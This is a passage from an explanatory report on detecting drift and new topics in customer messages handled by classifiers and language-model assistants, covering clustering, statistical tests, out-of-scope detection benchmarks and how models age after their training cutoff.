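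Word2Vec, which gives a word the same numbers in every context, did poorly throughout. BERT, an early language model, and TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, did well on some datasets and badly on others. The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI models, Ada-001 and Ada-002, all did well, and none was consistently the best. Scores rose with the number of clusters but levelled off at 6 to 10. They also rose with the number of embedding dimensions, but only up to about 256. Ada-002 produces 1,536 dimensions, so much of a long embedding may be redundant for this purpose.

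These embedding models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the design of the test. For the posts and comments, Gupta and colleagues drew the baseline and later samples from the same categories, so the experiment measured sensitivity to a changed mix of familiar topics and did not test the blind spot. A stronger response also doesn't by itself make an embedding a better monitor, because the embedding can respond strongly to changes that don't matter.

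Gupta and colleagues measured drift in a real deployment, using what people typed into the search bar of an online design platform. A neural network trained on the platform's own data turned each query into 384 numbers. The researchers computed the clusters from a baseline of 500,000 queries, then scored 1.3 million later queries, day by day, over two and a half months. The score rose in the fifth week and stayed up.

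Most of the increase came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English queries. An investigation found that the platform had changed its data pipeline for such queries that same week. Search bar users may not have changed their behaviour.

The score showed when the change happened, but finding the cause required looking at the cluster shares and the queries themselves. Users of Fiddler's monitoring product asked for help finding causes, so its developers added example messages and a list of distinctive words for each cluster, and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings.

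### Window length

Even if nothing has changed, two samples of messages will differ a little by chance, and a short window makes the difference larger. According to Ba, with k clusters, m messages in the window and a much larger baseline, the average score from chance alone is about (k − 1)/(8m) in natural logarithms, or (k − 1)/(5.5m) in base 2.

| Messages in window | 3 clusters | 10 clusters | 30 clusters |
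|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

The shift computed earlier scored 0.043, well above the chance score in every cell of the table. The loyalty questions, at 0.0002, would be indistinguishable from chance variation in a 1,000-message window, even with three clusters. Chance scores grow almost in proportion to the number of clusters. The search bar received about 17,000 queries a day, so chance had little effect on scores from a 24-hour window. A shop with 200 messages a day would need to pool several days or use few clusters.

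Daily windows make it easier to detect a one-day surge, and weekly windows a small but lasting change. If a delivery strike changes the mix of messages for one day, a seven-day window dilutes the change in each share to a seventh. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the score falls to about a forty-ninth, while the noise falls only to a seventh. Weekly windows also remove regular differences between weekdays and weekends, which a daily monitor would otherwise report as drift every Saturday.

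### Choice of baseline

The baseline has sampling noise too, and a longer window cannot remove it. Ba derives a formula for the window needed to detect a given shift. Take the move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) again, and suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level. With 1,000 baseline messages, the formula gives a window of about 146 messages. With 200 it gives 350, and with 150 it gives 837. With fewer than 128 baseline messages, no window is long enough. (Ba notes that another test, the G-test, is at least as sensitive to small shifts, so the real requirements may be lower.)

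The period a baseline comes from matters as much as its size. Training data are the natural choice for checking whether the model still receives the kind of text it learned from. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) did this for a classifier that recognises sentences about shopping, comparing its development data with each month's production text. But production data may have differed from the training data since launch, in which case the drift score starts high and later changes are harder to spot. Data from the first few weeks of production make a better baseline for detecting changes since launch.

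*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* uses a rolling baseline, comparing each batch with the one before. This reveals sudden changes and stops an old change from raising the score indefinitely, as happened with the search bar, but it can miss gradual drift. If the shift from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) takes ten weeks, each weekly step scores only about 0.0004 or 0.0005, which is close to the noise from 1,000 messages. A fixed baseline would show the full 0.043 by the end. Both baselines can be used together with little extra computation, and a sample from the same season last year would help with recurring drift such as the January returns.

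### Two-sample tests

Clustering discards everything about a message except its nearest centroid. Two-sample tests can instead use the full embeddings to judge whether two sets of messages plausibly come from the same distribution. A popular one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar messages are to one another:

MMD² = average similarity within old + average similarity within new − 2 × average similarity between old and new

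A function called a kernel scores the similarity of each pair of messages, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 for distant ones. The average similarity within the old messages is added to the average within the new ones, and twice the average between old and new is subtracted. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero, because an old message resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one. If the averages are 0.40 within the old messages, 0.42 within the new ones and 0.35 between them, the result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 0.70 = 0.12. To test whether 0.12 could be chance, software shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates. The shift is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one.

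Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can in principle detect loyalty questions inside the billing cluster, because they are closer to each other than to ordinary billing questions. It does not identify the messages responsible, and it requires a lot of computation for large samples. With 10,000 messages on each side, it compares about 200 million pairs.

A simpler option is to test one dimension at a time with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new values. Running hundreds of tests produces some false positives by chance, so a standard correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 384 dimensions and an overall level of 5%, drift is detected only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/384.

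Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the best-known early comparison of these tests. They used images of digits and everyday objects, and altered them by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a class, among other changes. The percentages are the shares of simulated shifts that each method detected:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
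|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful method monitors the probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces for each class, so it needs no embedding. For the shop, this would work well when the mix of known intents changes. It would be much weaker for the loyalty questions if the classifier gives them the same 94% for billing that it gives ordinary billing messages. Shifts that affected only a small share of the images were also hard to find. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the images, this method found 25% of the shifts with samples of 100 images and 66% with samples of 10,000.

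Earlier work left text for later study, and text did not simply follow the pattern found there. *DetAIL* (2022) describes an evaluation that tested detectors designed for low-dimensional sensor data on the embeddings used by text classifiers. It led to the conclusion that text needs its own detectors. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests to three text representations, with and without first reducing their dimensions.

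Nearest-neighbour tests use the full embeddings with less computation. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools old and new texts and counts how often the nearest neighbours of an old text are also old. With 500 of each and no drift, about half of those neighbours should be old. A clearly higher share means that the two samples occupy different regions of the embedding space. In speed tests on up to 32,768 points, MMD ran out of memory before this test did. However, the method saves the most computation when the old sample is the smaller one, and in drift monitoring the old sample is usually larger. Zakharov and colleagues tested the method on detecting machine-written text and unsupported answers, where it was competitive with other methods, but they did not test it on text that changes over time.

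### A classifier that separates old from new

The method in the last row of the *Failing Loudly* table trains a second classifier to guess whether a message comes from the baseline or the window. The classifier is trained on half of each sample and tested on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, it should be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy well above 50% is evidence of drift.

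A small new topic raises the classifier's accuracy only slightly. Suppose the test half contains equal numbers of old and new messages, 4% of the new ones concern loyalty points, and everything else is unchanged. A classifier that recognises every loyalty question can reach at most 52% accuracy, because it can't tell whether the other messages are old or new. With 2,500 test messages, 52% is only two standard errors above chance.

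The same classifier can still be very useful, because it can rank the new messages by how confidently it labels them "new". The loyalty questions should come first, and a person who reads the top twenty would quickly see the theme. Rabanser and colleagues found such examples helpful throughout their experiments. In one case, their tests detected drift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposed to be alike. The top examples included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which was a real but harmless shift.

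### MAUVE and perplexity

Operators can also track drift by taking measures built to judge how closely a language model's writing resembles human writing and using them to compare new messages with old ones. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) separates two faults of a model, producing text that people would not write and failing to produce text that they would. In a support queue, the equivalents are a new topic appearing and an old one disappearing.

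MAUVE compares P and Q with a series of mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. For each mixture it calculates KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, and plots one against the other. The score is the area under the curve, which equals 1 when the distributions are identical and falls as they separate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which comes from the single point on the curve where λ = ½, rises as they separate.

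The more important difference for drift is that MAUVE runs k-means on both samples together, so a new topic can get its own cluster. If the loyalty questions get one, the shares change from (60%, 30%, 10%, 0%) to (57.6%, 28.8%, 9.6%, 4%), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence becomes 0.020, about a hundred times the score they produced inside the billing cluster. With samples of equal size, the loyalty questions make up only 2% of the pooled messages, so there must be enough clusters for them to get their own. The clusters also change each time the software runs, which makes scores from different weeks harder to compare.

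Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens in a message probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. An operator can train a small model on the baseline and watch whether the perplexity of incoming messages rises. New topics, slang and misspellings should raise it.

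But although perplexity can reveal unfamiliar messages, it can miss a topic's disappearance. If customers stop asking about delivery, the remaining messages may be as familiar as before, so the average perplexity need not rise. It could even fall if delivery questions were harder to predict than the rest. Pillutla and colleagues similarly argue, in their own setting, that a perplexity score corresponds to one point of the comparison and cannot represent both kinds of fault.

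### Words, grammar and meaning

A single score also doesn't show what kind of change took place. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides drift into three parts and measures each for individual texts.

Vocabulary drift is a change in how often content words occur, meaning mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity for a very simple model that knows only how frequent each word was in training:

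vocabulary drift of a text = −(sum of log(training frequency of each content word)) / (number of content words)

If a message has three content words with frequencies of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, their average negative log frequency (using natural logs) is about 6.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1,000. The measure ignores similarity of meaning, so it treats "parcel" and "package" as entirely different words. This can be an advantage, because a model may also be sensitive to word choice.

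Structural drift is a change in grammar. To measure it, software replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech, then calculates how unpredictable each tag is from the four before it, based on patterns in the training data. "My parcel is late" and "Your app is slow" share no content words but have the same structure. When customers move from full sentences in email to fragments in an app, this measure should rise even if they write about the same things.

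Measures of semantic drift compare a word's embedding in the new text with its embeddings in the training texts to find changes of meaning that word counts miss. In the shop's old messages, "points" might mostly mean collection points for parcels. After the loyalty scheme launches, it means rewards, and its embedding changes because the surrounding words differ.

Chang and colleagues tested whether drift measures could predict when a model would be wrong. They trained models on one type of text and tested them on another, using Amazon reviews split either by product category or by year, and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first result in each entry below is how well a measure ranked texts by the chance of a correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the error in predicting overall accuracy, as a percentage of the error from assuming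 that accuracy stays the same.

| Measure | Reviews by category | Reviews by year | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of token frequencies | 0.52; 98% | 0.53; 106% | 0.50; 119% |
| Embedding distance, general model | 0.56; 94% | 0.56; 92% | 0.51; 108% |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 0.60; 52% | 0.60; 85% | 0.53; 81% |
| Embedding distance, model trained for the task | 0.82; 82% | 0.83; 237% | 0.68; 142% |

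The three-part measure predicted accuracy better than the other measures on all three datasets, but ranked individual texts only slightly better than guessing. Distances in the task model's own embeddings were good at finding the texts most likely to be misclassified, although they could more than double the error in predicted accuracy. An operator could reasonably use these distances to choose messages for staff to check, but not to estimate how far accuracy has fallen.

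The comparison is less decisive than the percentages make it look. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points in the split by year and by less than two points in the others, so there was little decline to predict. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also did poorly because it was applied to one text at a time, where most words have a count of zero. That result is weak evidence of how the divergence would perform on the cluster shares of a thousand messages.

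### Deciding what to look for in advance

Good evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78 sources, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and only nine tested the approach or tool in live production.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a trade-off in any measure that an operator fixes beforehand. A monitor tuned to mentions of refunds will react quickly to a change in refund messages but may miss everything else. One that measures general distance from the baseline covers more kinds of change but reacts more slowly to each.

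After every message, their alternative revises its estimate of what has changed. It works like a series of bets. Software uses the messages seen so far to build a function that should give high values to texts written after the change. It applies the function to the next message and subtracts the average value on a small set of earlier texts. If the new message scores 0.9 and the earlier ones average 0.4, the difference is 0.5, and with a stake of one half the accumulated winnings grow by 25%. Without drift, gains and losses should roughly cancel out, so large winnings are evidence of a change. Because the software chooses each bet before the next message arrives, it can keep adapting while false alarms remain controllable. In the experiments, sets of 30 earlier texts were enough.

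In one test, Zhou and colleagues took a stream of restaurant reviews and raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The adaptive monitors detected this sooner than the fixed ones. The fastest used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon generated one about whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a description of ambience in advance was surprisingly slow, apparently because a few example phrases poorly predict which way embeddings will move.

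However, this change was large and sudden, and the method assumes that earlier messages are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A support queue with a different mix of messages at weekends breaks that assumption, so the monitor's bets might succeed on Saturday even if the weekly pattern is the same as usual.

The other text experiment used real clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and corrected by clinicians. Zhou and colleagues compared the rheumatology department's drafts and corrections from the 60 days before and after the supplier updated the scribe's model. The adaptive monitors again did best, but this time those using embeddings were faster than the one using questions, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The hospital's operations team nevertheless found the questions more useful.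 The answers showed that clinicians now spent less effort reorganising notes and deleting redundant text, which matched what the rheumatologists reported.

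## What happens when customers raise a topic the system was not built for?

Suppose the shop learns that a kettle it sells can leak boiling water. It emails the buyers and tells them to stop using the kettle, throw it away and claim a full refund. The next week, 4% of customer messages are about the kettle. The classifier still has only its three intents, and the assistant's help pages were written before the warning.

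A customer writes, "My kettle is leaking, what should I do?" Complaints about faulty goods have usually gone to the returns team, so the classifier picks "returns". *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as assigning a new topic to the "least wrong" existing class. Three days later, the returns team sends a postage label. The customer should have thrown the kettle away, but may still be using it.

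The assistant fails in a different way, by answering from the wrong policy. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. The closest passage is the ordinary returns policy, which covers unused goods for 30 days after purchase, so the assistant replies, politely and fluently, that a kettle bought last spring is too old to return. Adding the warning to the help pages will fix this only if the search finds it and the model follows it instead of the returns policy.

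The weekly report is wrong too. If every kettle message lands in returns and the rest of the traffic keeps its 60/30/10 mix, the returns share rises from 10% to 13.6%. The word "kettle" isn't in the report, so a manager who sees returns up by a third might order better size charts.

Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, found this kind of distorted report in real data. They trained models to classify tweets about vaccination as positive, neutral or negative, then averaged the results into a weekly index from −1 to 1. For each of two model types, they compared a version left unchanged after August 2018 with versions retrained on new data every 90 days. The retrained models showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and dropping further in 2020. The unchanged version of the simpler model missed the decline entirely and ended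 0.3 points higher than the retrained one. The unchanged version of the stronger model, based on BERT, made a similar but smaller error.

Anti-vaccine tweets had changed faster than the others, which probably explains why the old models overestimated how positive sentiment toward vaccines was. The retrained models were only mediocre, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Chatbots in early 2020

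The coronavirus pandemic led customers to raise the same new topic with thousands of chatbots within weeks. Kasisto, a company that supplies virtual assistants to banks, first noticed the topic in Asia-Pacific conversations in late January, according to American Banker's *Bank chatbots work coronavirus into the conversation*. Customers of North American banks were raising it by 14 February, and mentions surged worldwide in mid-March. Operators who spotted the first messages therefore had several weeks to prepare for the surge.

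But customers' questions kept changing. They first asked what the virus was, then whether branches were open and safe, and then whether they could defer payments or avoid fees. An intent built in February to explain the virus would have matched many of the later messages and returned the wrong answer.

Dashbot, a company that analyses chatbot traffic, reported in *the impact of coronavirus on chatbots* (2020) that about 2% of the chatbots on its platform received a message about the virus in January, compared with nearly a quarter in the month before mid-April. These figures count chatbots that received at least one such message, so the topic's share of all messages could have been tiny. Dashbot also notes that Amazon gave developers of add-ons for its voice assistant Alexa only the detected intent and details such as a city, not the user's full sentence. These developers therefore could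 not read the messages to find out what was new.

Voice assistants also had trouble recognizing the word "coronavirus". Voicebot's *What Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant Say About the Coronavirus* (2020) reports that Alexa transcribed it as "carotid virus", "cordova virus" and "carnivore virus". A search of the transcripts for "coronavirus" would have missed all three. Some of Alexa's user-contributed answers were also out of date.

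Goh, Wong and Yap (2021), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 Information Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, scored six assistants on the relevance, accuracy and other qualities of their answers. Google Assistant averaged 84.0%, Alexa 43.1% and Microsoft's Cortana 13.3%. The study didn't include scores on older topics, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from COVID-19 being a new topic.

### Three ways to reject a message

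Out-of-scope detection is meant to identify messages that fit none of the known intents, so that the system can ask the customer to rephrase or pass the message to a person. The simplest method is to reject any message whose highest intent score falls below a confidence threshold. If the classifier gives a kettle message 60% for returns, 27% for billing and 13% for delivery, a threshold of 70% rejects it. "How do I return my leaking kettle?" might get 95% for returns and pass, because its wording closely resembles ordinary returns messages.

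Another method, unlike the nearest-centroid histogram, limits how far a message may lie from the known clusters in embedding space. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, divide the training messages for each intent into two clusters and give each cluster a radius:

radius = average distance from the centroid + λ × standard deviation of those distances

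The detector rejects a message if it lies outside every cluster's radius. If a cluster's messages lie an average distance of 19 from its centroid, with a standard deviation of 2, and λ = 0.5, the radius is 19 + 0.5 × 2 = 20. A message about a kettle that lies 23 from the centroid is outside this radius. With a larger λ, the detector would accept more unusual messages on known topics, but also more messages on new topics.

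The third method adds a "none of these" class. Developers collect messages that fit no intent and train the classifier on them as one more intent. But no sample can represent everything customers might say, so a class trained on jokes and questions about the weather may not catch messages about kettles. If a large language model does the classifying, developers can instead list the intents in the prompt and allow "none of these" as an answer, with no training examples.

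### The CLINC150 benchmark

In 2019 most public datasets for intent classification had no out-of-scope messages, so developers could not use them to measure how well a system recognized such messages. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that did include them, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. For each intent, 100 queries are for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for testing.

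Another 1,200 queries are out of scope, and 1,000 of these are for testing. Paid crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope queries, so the two sets are similar in style. Some out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who were asked to write a query for one intent but wrote one that fitted none. Others came from prompts on topics outside the 150 intents, but only about 69% of the resulting queries were out of scope, so the researchers had to check them by hand.

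Larson and colleagues mainly measured in-scope accuracy (the share of ordinary queries given the right intent) and out-of-scope recall (the share of out-of-scope queries the system rejects). BERT classified 96.9% of ordinary queries correctly but rejected only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. More out-of-scope training examples and a confidence threshold each helped, but the best system in the study still failed to reject a third of out-of-scope queries.

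In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, on the same benchmark. They trained RoBERTa on the benchmark but gave Claude only the list of intents.

| System | Out-of-scope method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
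| BERT, 2019 | Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, 2019 | Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa (a chatbot toolkit), 2019 | Extra class, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, 2026 | Extra class, 250 examples | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026 | Option in the prompt | 89.2% | 85.6% |

The trained classifier did no better than its 2019 counterpart. The language model, Claude, caught far more out-of-scope queries but made more mistakes on ordinary ones. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude may have seen some of it in training, which would inflate its score.

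In a second experiment, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two halves and trained a RoBERTa classifier on one. It scored 96.8% on that half and 0% on the other, because it could not output the other half's labels. Claude scored about 94% on each half when given that half's list of intents. An operator using a language model can therefore add "kettle warning" to the list and use it immediately, but somebody first has to know that the topic exists.

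Out-of-scope messages may be harder to detect when a system has a longer list of intents to choose from. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found on one dataset that every language model it tested detected these messages better when given a shorter list.

### Missed topics and rejected customers

Xu and colleagues report higher out-of-scope scores than the rival methods they tested, but their results show that such a gain can come with worse performance on known intents. They hid some of CLINC150's intents during training and treated them as new topics. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejected messages that really were out of scope. When the system had trained on 75% of the intents, its out-of-scope F1 was 87.1, against 86.0 for the best rival, but its F1 on known intents was 66.3, against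 88.4 for the same rival.

Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the classifiers that run after the detector and suggest replacing them, but that may not be enough. They set λ to 0.5 on this benchmark, so if distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's training messages lie outside its radius. Some of these will fall inside another cluster, but the detector rejects the rest, and no later classifier can recover them.

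Real customer messages are harder than benchmark queries. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,492 messages from a deployed system with 42 intents. A small classifier handles the messages it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model, which picks one of the classifier's top three intents or rejects the message. In a test that sent every message to the language model, extra training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed near 51%, so about half the rejected messages were ones the system was built to handle.

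On public data from an online gaming company's chatbot, Zaera and colleagues' system rejected 75% of out-of-scope messages and classified 56% of in-scope ones correctly. A competing method rejected 95% of out-of-scope messages but classified only 41% of in-scope ones correctly. About 68% of the test messages were out of scope, which favors a system that rejects many messages.

Overall accuracy on CLINC150 depends on the share of out-of-scope messages. They make up 18% of the test set, on which Rodrigues and Vas found RoBERTa and Claude statistically tied, at 89.1% and 88.5%. If only 4% of messages were out of scope and each model's accuracy on in-scope and out-of-scope messages stayed the same, RoBERTa would score 94.5% and Claude 89.1%.

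Their figures also imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of ordinary queries and RoBERTa about 0.24%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 support messages, assuming that the kettle is the only new topic:

| Kettle messages | Claude: kettle messages caught | Claude: ordinary messages rejected | RoBERTa: kettle messages caught | RoBERTa: ordinary messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
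| 182 (as in the benchmark) | 156 | 29 | 106 | 2 |
| 40 | 34 | 34 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 35 | 6 | 2 |

Larson and colleagues argue that a missed out-of-scope query is worse than a needless rejection, because the first produces a completely wrong response and the second only asks the user to try again. How much worse it has to be depends on how common the topic is. With 40 kettle messages, Claude's extra catches justify its extra rejections if a miss does at least three times as much harm as a rejection. With 10 messages, a miss must do about 12 times as much. For a kettle that can scald people, that seems an easy case for the stricter detector. For a question about gift wrapping it probably isn't. (This leaves out ordinary messages sent to the wrong intent, where Claude also did worse.)

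The table understates how much the results could vary. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries cover many subjects, while kettle messages resemble one another, so a detector with 58% recall on the benchmark might catch nearly all of the kettle messages or almost none.

Speed and cost matter too. Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa, running locally, typically responded in 2.4 milliseconds, while Claude took 981 milliseconds and cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. Claude's delay would matter more in a voice system than in a ticket queue.

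### Finding and naming the topic

Rejecting a message prevents the wrong automatic reply, but staff still need to learn that dozens of customers are asking about the same thing. They can look for bursts, which are sudden increases in how often a word appears. If "kettle" normally appears in two messages a week and now appears in 40, a simple count will show the increase.

Topics that few customers raise are harder to detect. If only five of the shop's 1,000 weekly messages concern the leak, "kettle" appears about seven times. An alarm set at eight would miss it, and even at that threshold, tracking 1,000 words that each normally appear twice a week would produce about one false alarm a week by chance. Customers who write "it burned me" without naming the product lower the count further.

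Clustering the rejected messages can group different wordings of the same problem. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) adds language models before and after this step. The first model splits each conversation into themes and extracts the customer's concerns, and software sorts the concerns into seven service groups. HDBSCAN then clusters the concerns within each group, and a language model gives each cluster a title and description. Sorting first makes the clusters more specific, but it could split a small topic across groups. If the five kettle concerns went to three different groups, no group would have enough of them to form a cluster.

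Gretz, Toledo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, tested how well clustering finds users' intents in real conversations. Their chatbot, VIRA, answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and its staff added intents as guidelines and variants changed, eventually reaching 181. The researchers used four methods to identify each month's main intents from the messages alone, in 8,088 conversations from July 2021 to May 2022. They compared the results with the intents identified by VIRA's finished classifier. The best method found about 45% of the intents.

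That figure probably understates what clustering can do. The researchers limited the number of clusters to roughly the square root of the number of messages, which in nine of the ten months was fewer than the number of intents to find. They also did little tuning, and the classifier they scored the results against made mistakes. But the test was lenient in counting only intents that VIRA's staff had already discovered, so a topic that both staff and software had missed would not lower the score.

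A standard topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities, so one message can be partly about a kettle and partly about a refund. An operator can fit the model to several months of messages and plot each topic's share over time. Gretz and colleagues made similar plots from their clusters. Questions about the Omicron variant rose in December 2021 and January 2022, and interest in boosters peaked in December and April, in line with events. Those were major news stories, and smaller topics can be harder to see. With 20 topics and 1,000 messages, each topic has an average of 50 messages' worth of text, so five messages about a kettle would probably be absorbed into a broader topic such as faulty goods.

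You et al. combine several of these ideas in a framework for classifiers that run on a language model. Experts first propose a set of classes. A language model then reads the messages without seeing those classes and names the topics it finds. A table called an alignment matrix shows how many messages fall into each combination of class and topic, which helps staff spot classes that are too broad or mix different subjects. In the shop's table, "leaking kettle" would have its own column, with nearly all its messages in the returns row. Staff use the table to rewrite the class definitions in the prompt, add subclasses, and include examples of difficult cases that reviewers have settled.

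After deployment, the framework monitors for new topics in three main ways:

- **Class shares:** A chi-squared test checks whether the mix of assigned classes has changed. With 1,000 messages in each period and 40 about the kettle, the shop's statistic would be about 6.2, just above the 5% cutoff of 6.0. With five, it would be about 0.1. Even a significant result would show only that "returns" had grown.
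- **Distance within a class:** The average distance of new messages from their class's centroid should rise if a class starts to absorb unrelated messages. Five kettle messages among 100 ordinary returns would barely move the average.
- **A fresh search for topics:** The language model again names topics in a sample of recent messages, and software checks whether any differ from all the existing class descriptions. This is the most direct check, but it depends on the sample. If 0.5% of messages concern the kettle, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none and only an 8% chance of containing three or more.

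You and colleagues illustrate the framework with invented examples and don't report how often these checks find new topics in live traffic.

A language model's label for a cluster also needs checking. "Product returns" would be a reasonable title for a cluster of kettle messages, but it would leave out the danger. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) adds that an unfamiliar group of messages may be a new topic or just a new way of expressing an old intent. A new topic may need a new intent, while new wording may need only more examples of the existing one. Reading a few of the messages is the surest way to tell which it is.

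### How models age

Models fall behind as the world and its vocabulary change, even when no single event makes the change obvious. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Mind the Gap* by training two language models on equal amounts of text. One model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. On other articles from those two years, the first model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the dataset, and the gap widened with time.

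The older model fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Its perplexity was 110 for newly common words, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 for all words. Making the model larger did not remove the problem, but context helped. Perplexity was about 695 the first time a new word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, provided the first was still within the text the model could use. This suggests why it helps to put a current document in an assistant's prompt, though predicting a word is easier than answering a question about it.

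The effect on classifiers depends heavily on the task. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained models for eight tasks on text from different years. They tested the models for each task on the same later texts, so that a harder test year would not be mistaken for a model becoming outdated. Over five years, the F1 score for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points, while the score for predicting a Yelp review's star rating fell by about one. Label shift may explain part of the drop for tweets, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. A support classifier's drop could be anywhere in this range, depending on how often the company's products and policies change.

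*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that recent models still do best on text from years close to their training data, and that their performance falls more on later text than on earlier text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites earlier work in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on questions about the future. It also cites a medical study in which models often gave outdated verdicts because older literature dominated their training data.

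A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, is only a rough guide to what it knows. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on code for successive versions of software libraries. GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of December 2025, after the release of every version in the test, yet it too did worse on features that had changed than on stable ones. The gap was largest for the newest versions, while scores on the stable features stayed flat. The study attributes the decline to how little code using the newest versions had accumulated by the time of training. By the same reasoning, a model could know a company's old returns policy better than a new one announced a month before the cutoff.

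*LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated events and found that their knowledge cutoffs could differ from the dates their providers gave by months or even years. Some models had several partial cutoffs. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to invent an answer. An operator who chooses a small model to save money should test how it handles such questions.

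These studies do not give a single rate at which models become outdated, partly because results depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on research papers published over 26 months. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers, but not on questions a language model wrote about the same papers. A decline found in earlier tests also disappeared when a language model reworded the questions without changing the answers. A shop that checks its assistant with questions written by another language model could therefore miss a decline that questions in customers' own words would reveal.

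## How do spam and phishing messages outrun a trained filter?

Unlike customers writing to support, many spammers choose their words to get past a classifier, so a mail filter changes the mail it receives. Spam's topics and its share of all mail also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Fawcett documented these changes in the early 2000s.

### The share of spam

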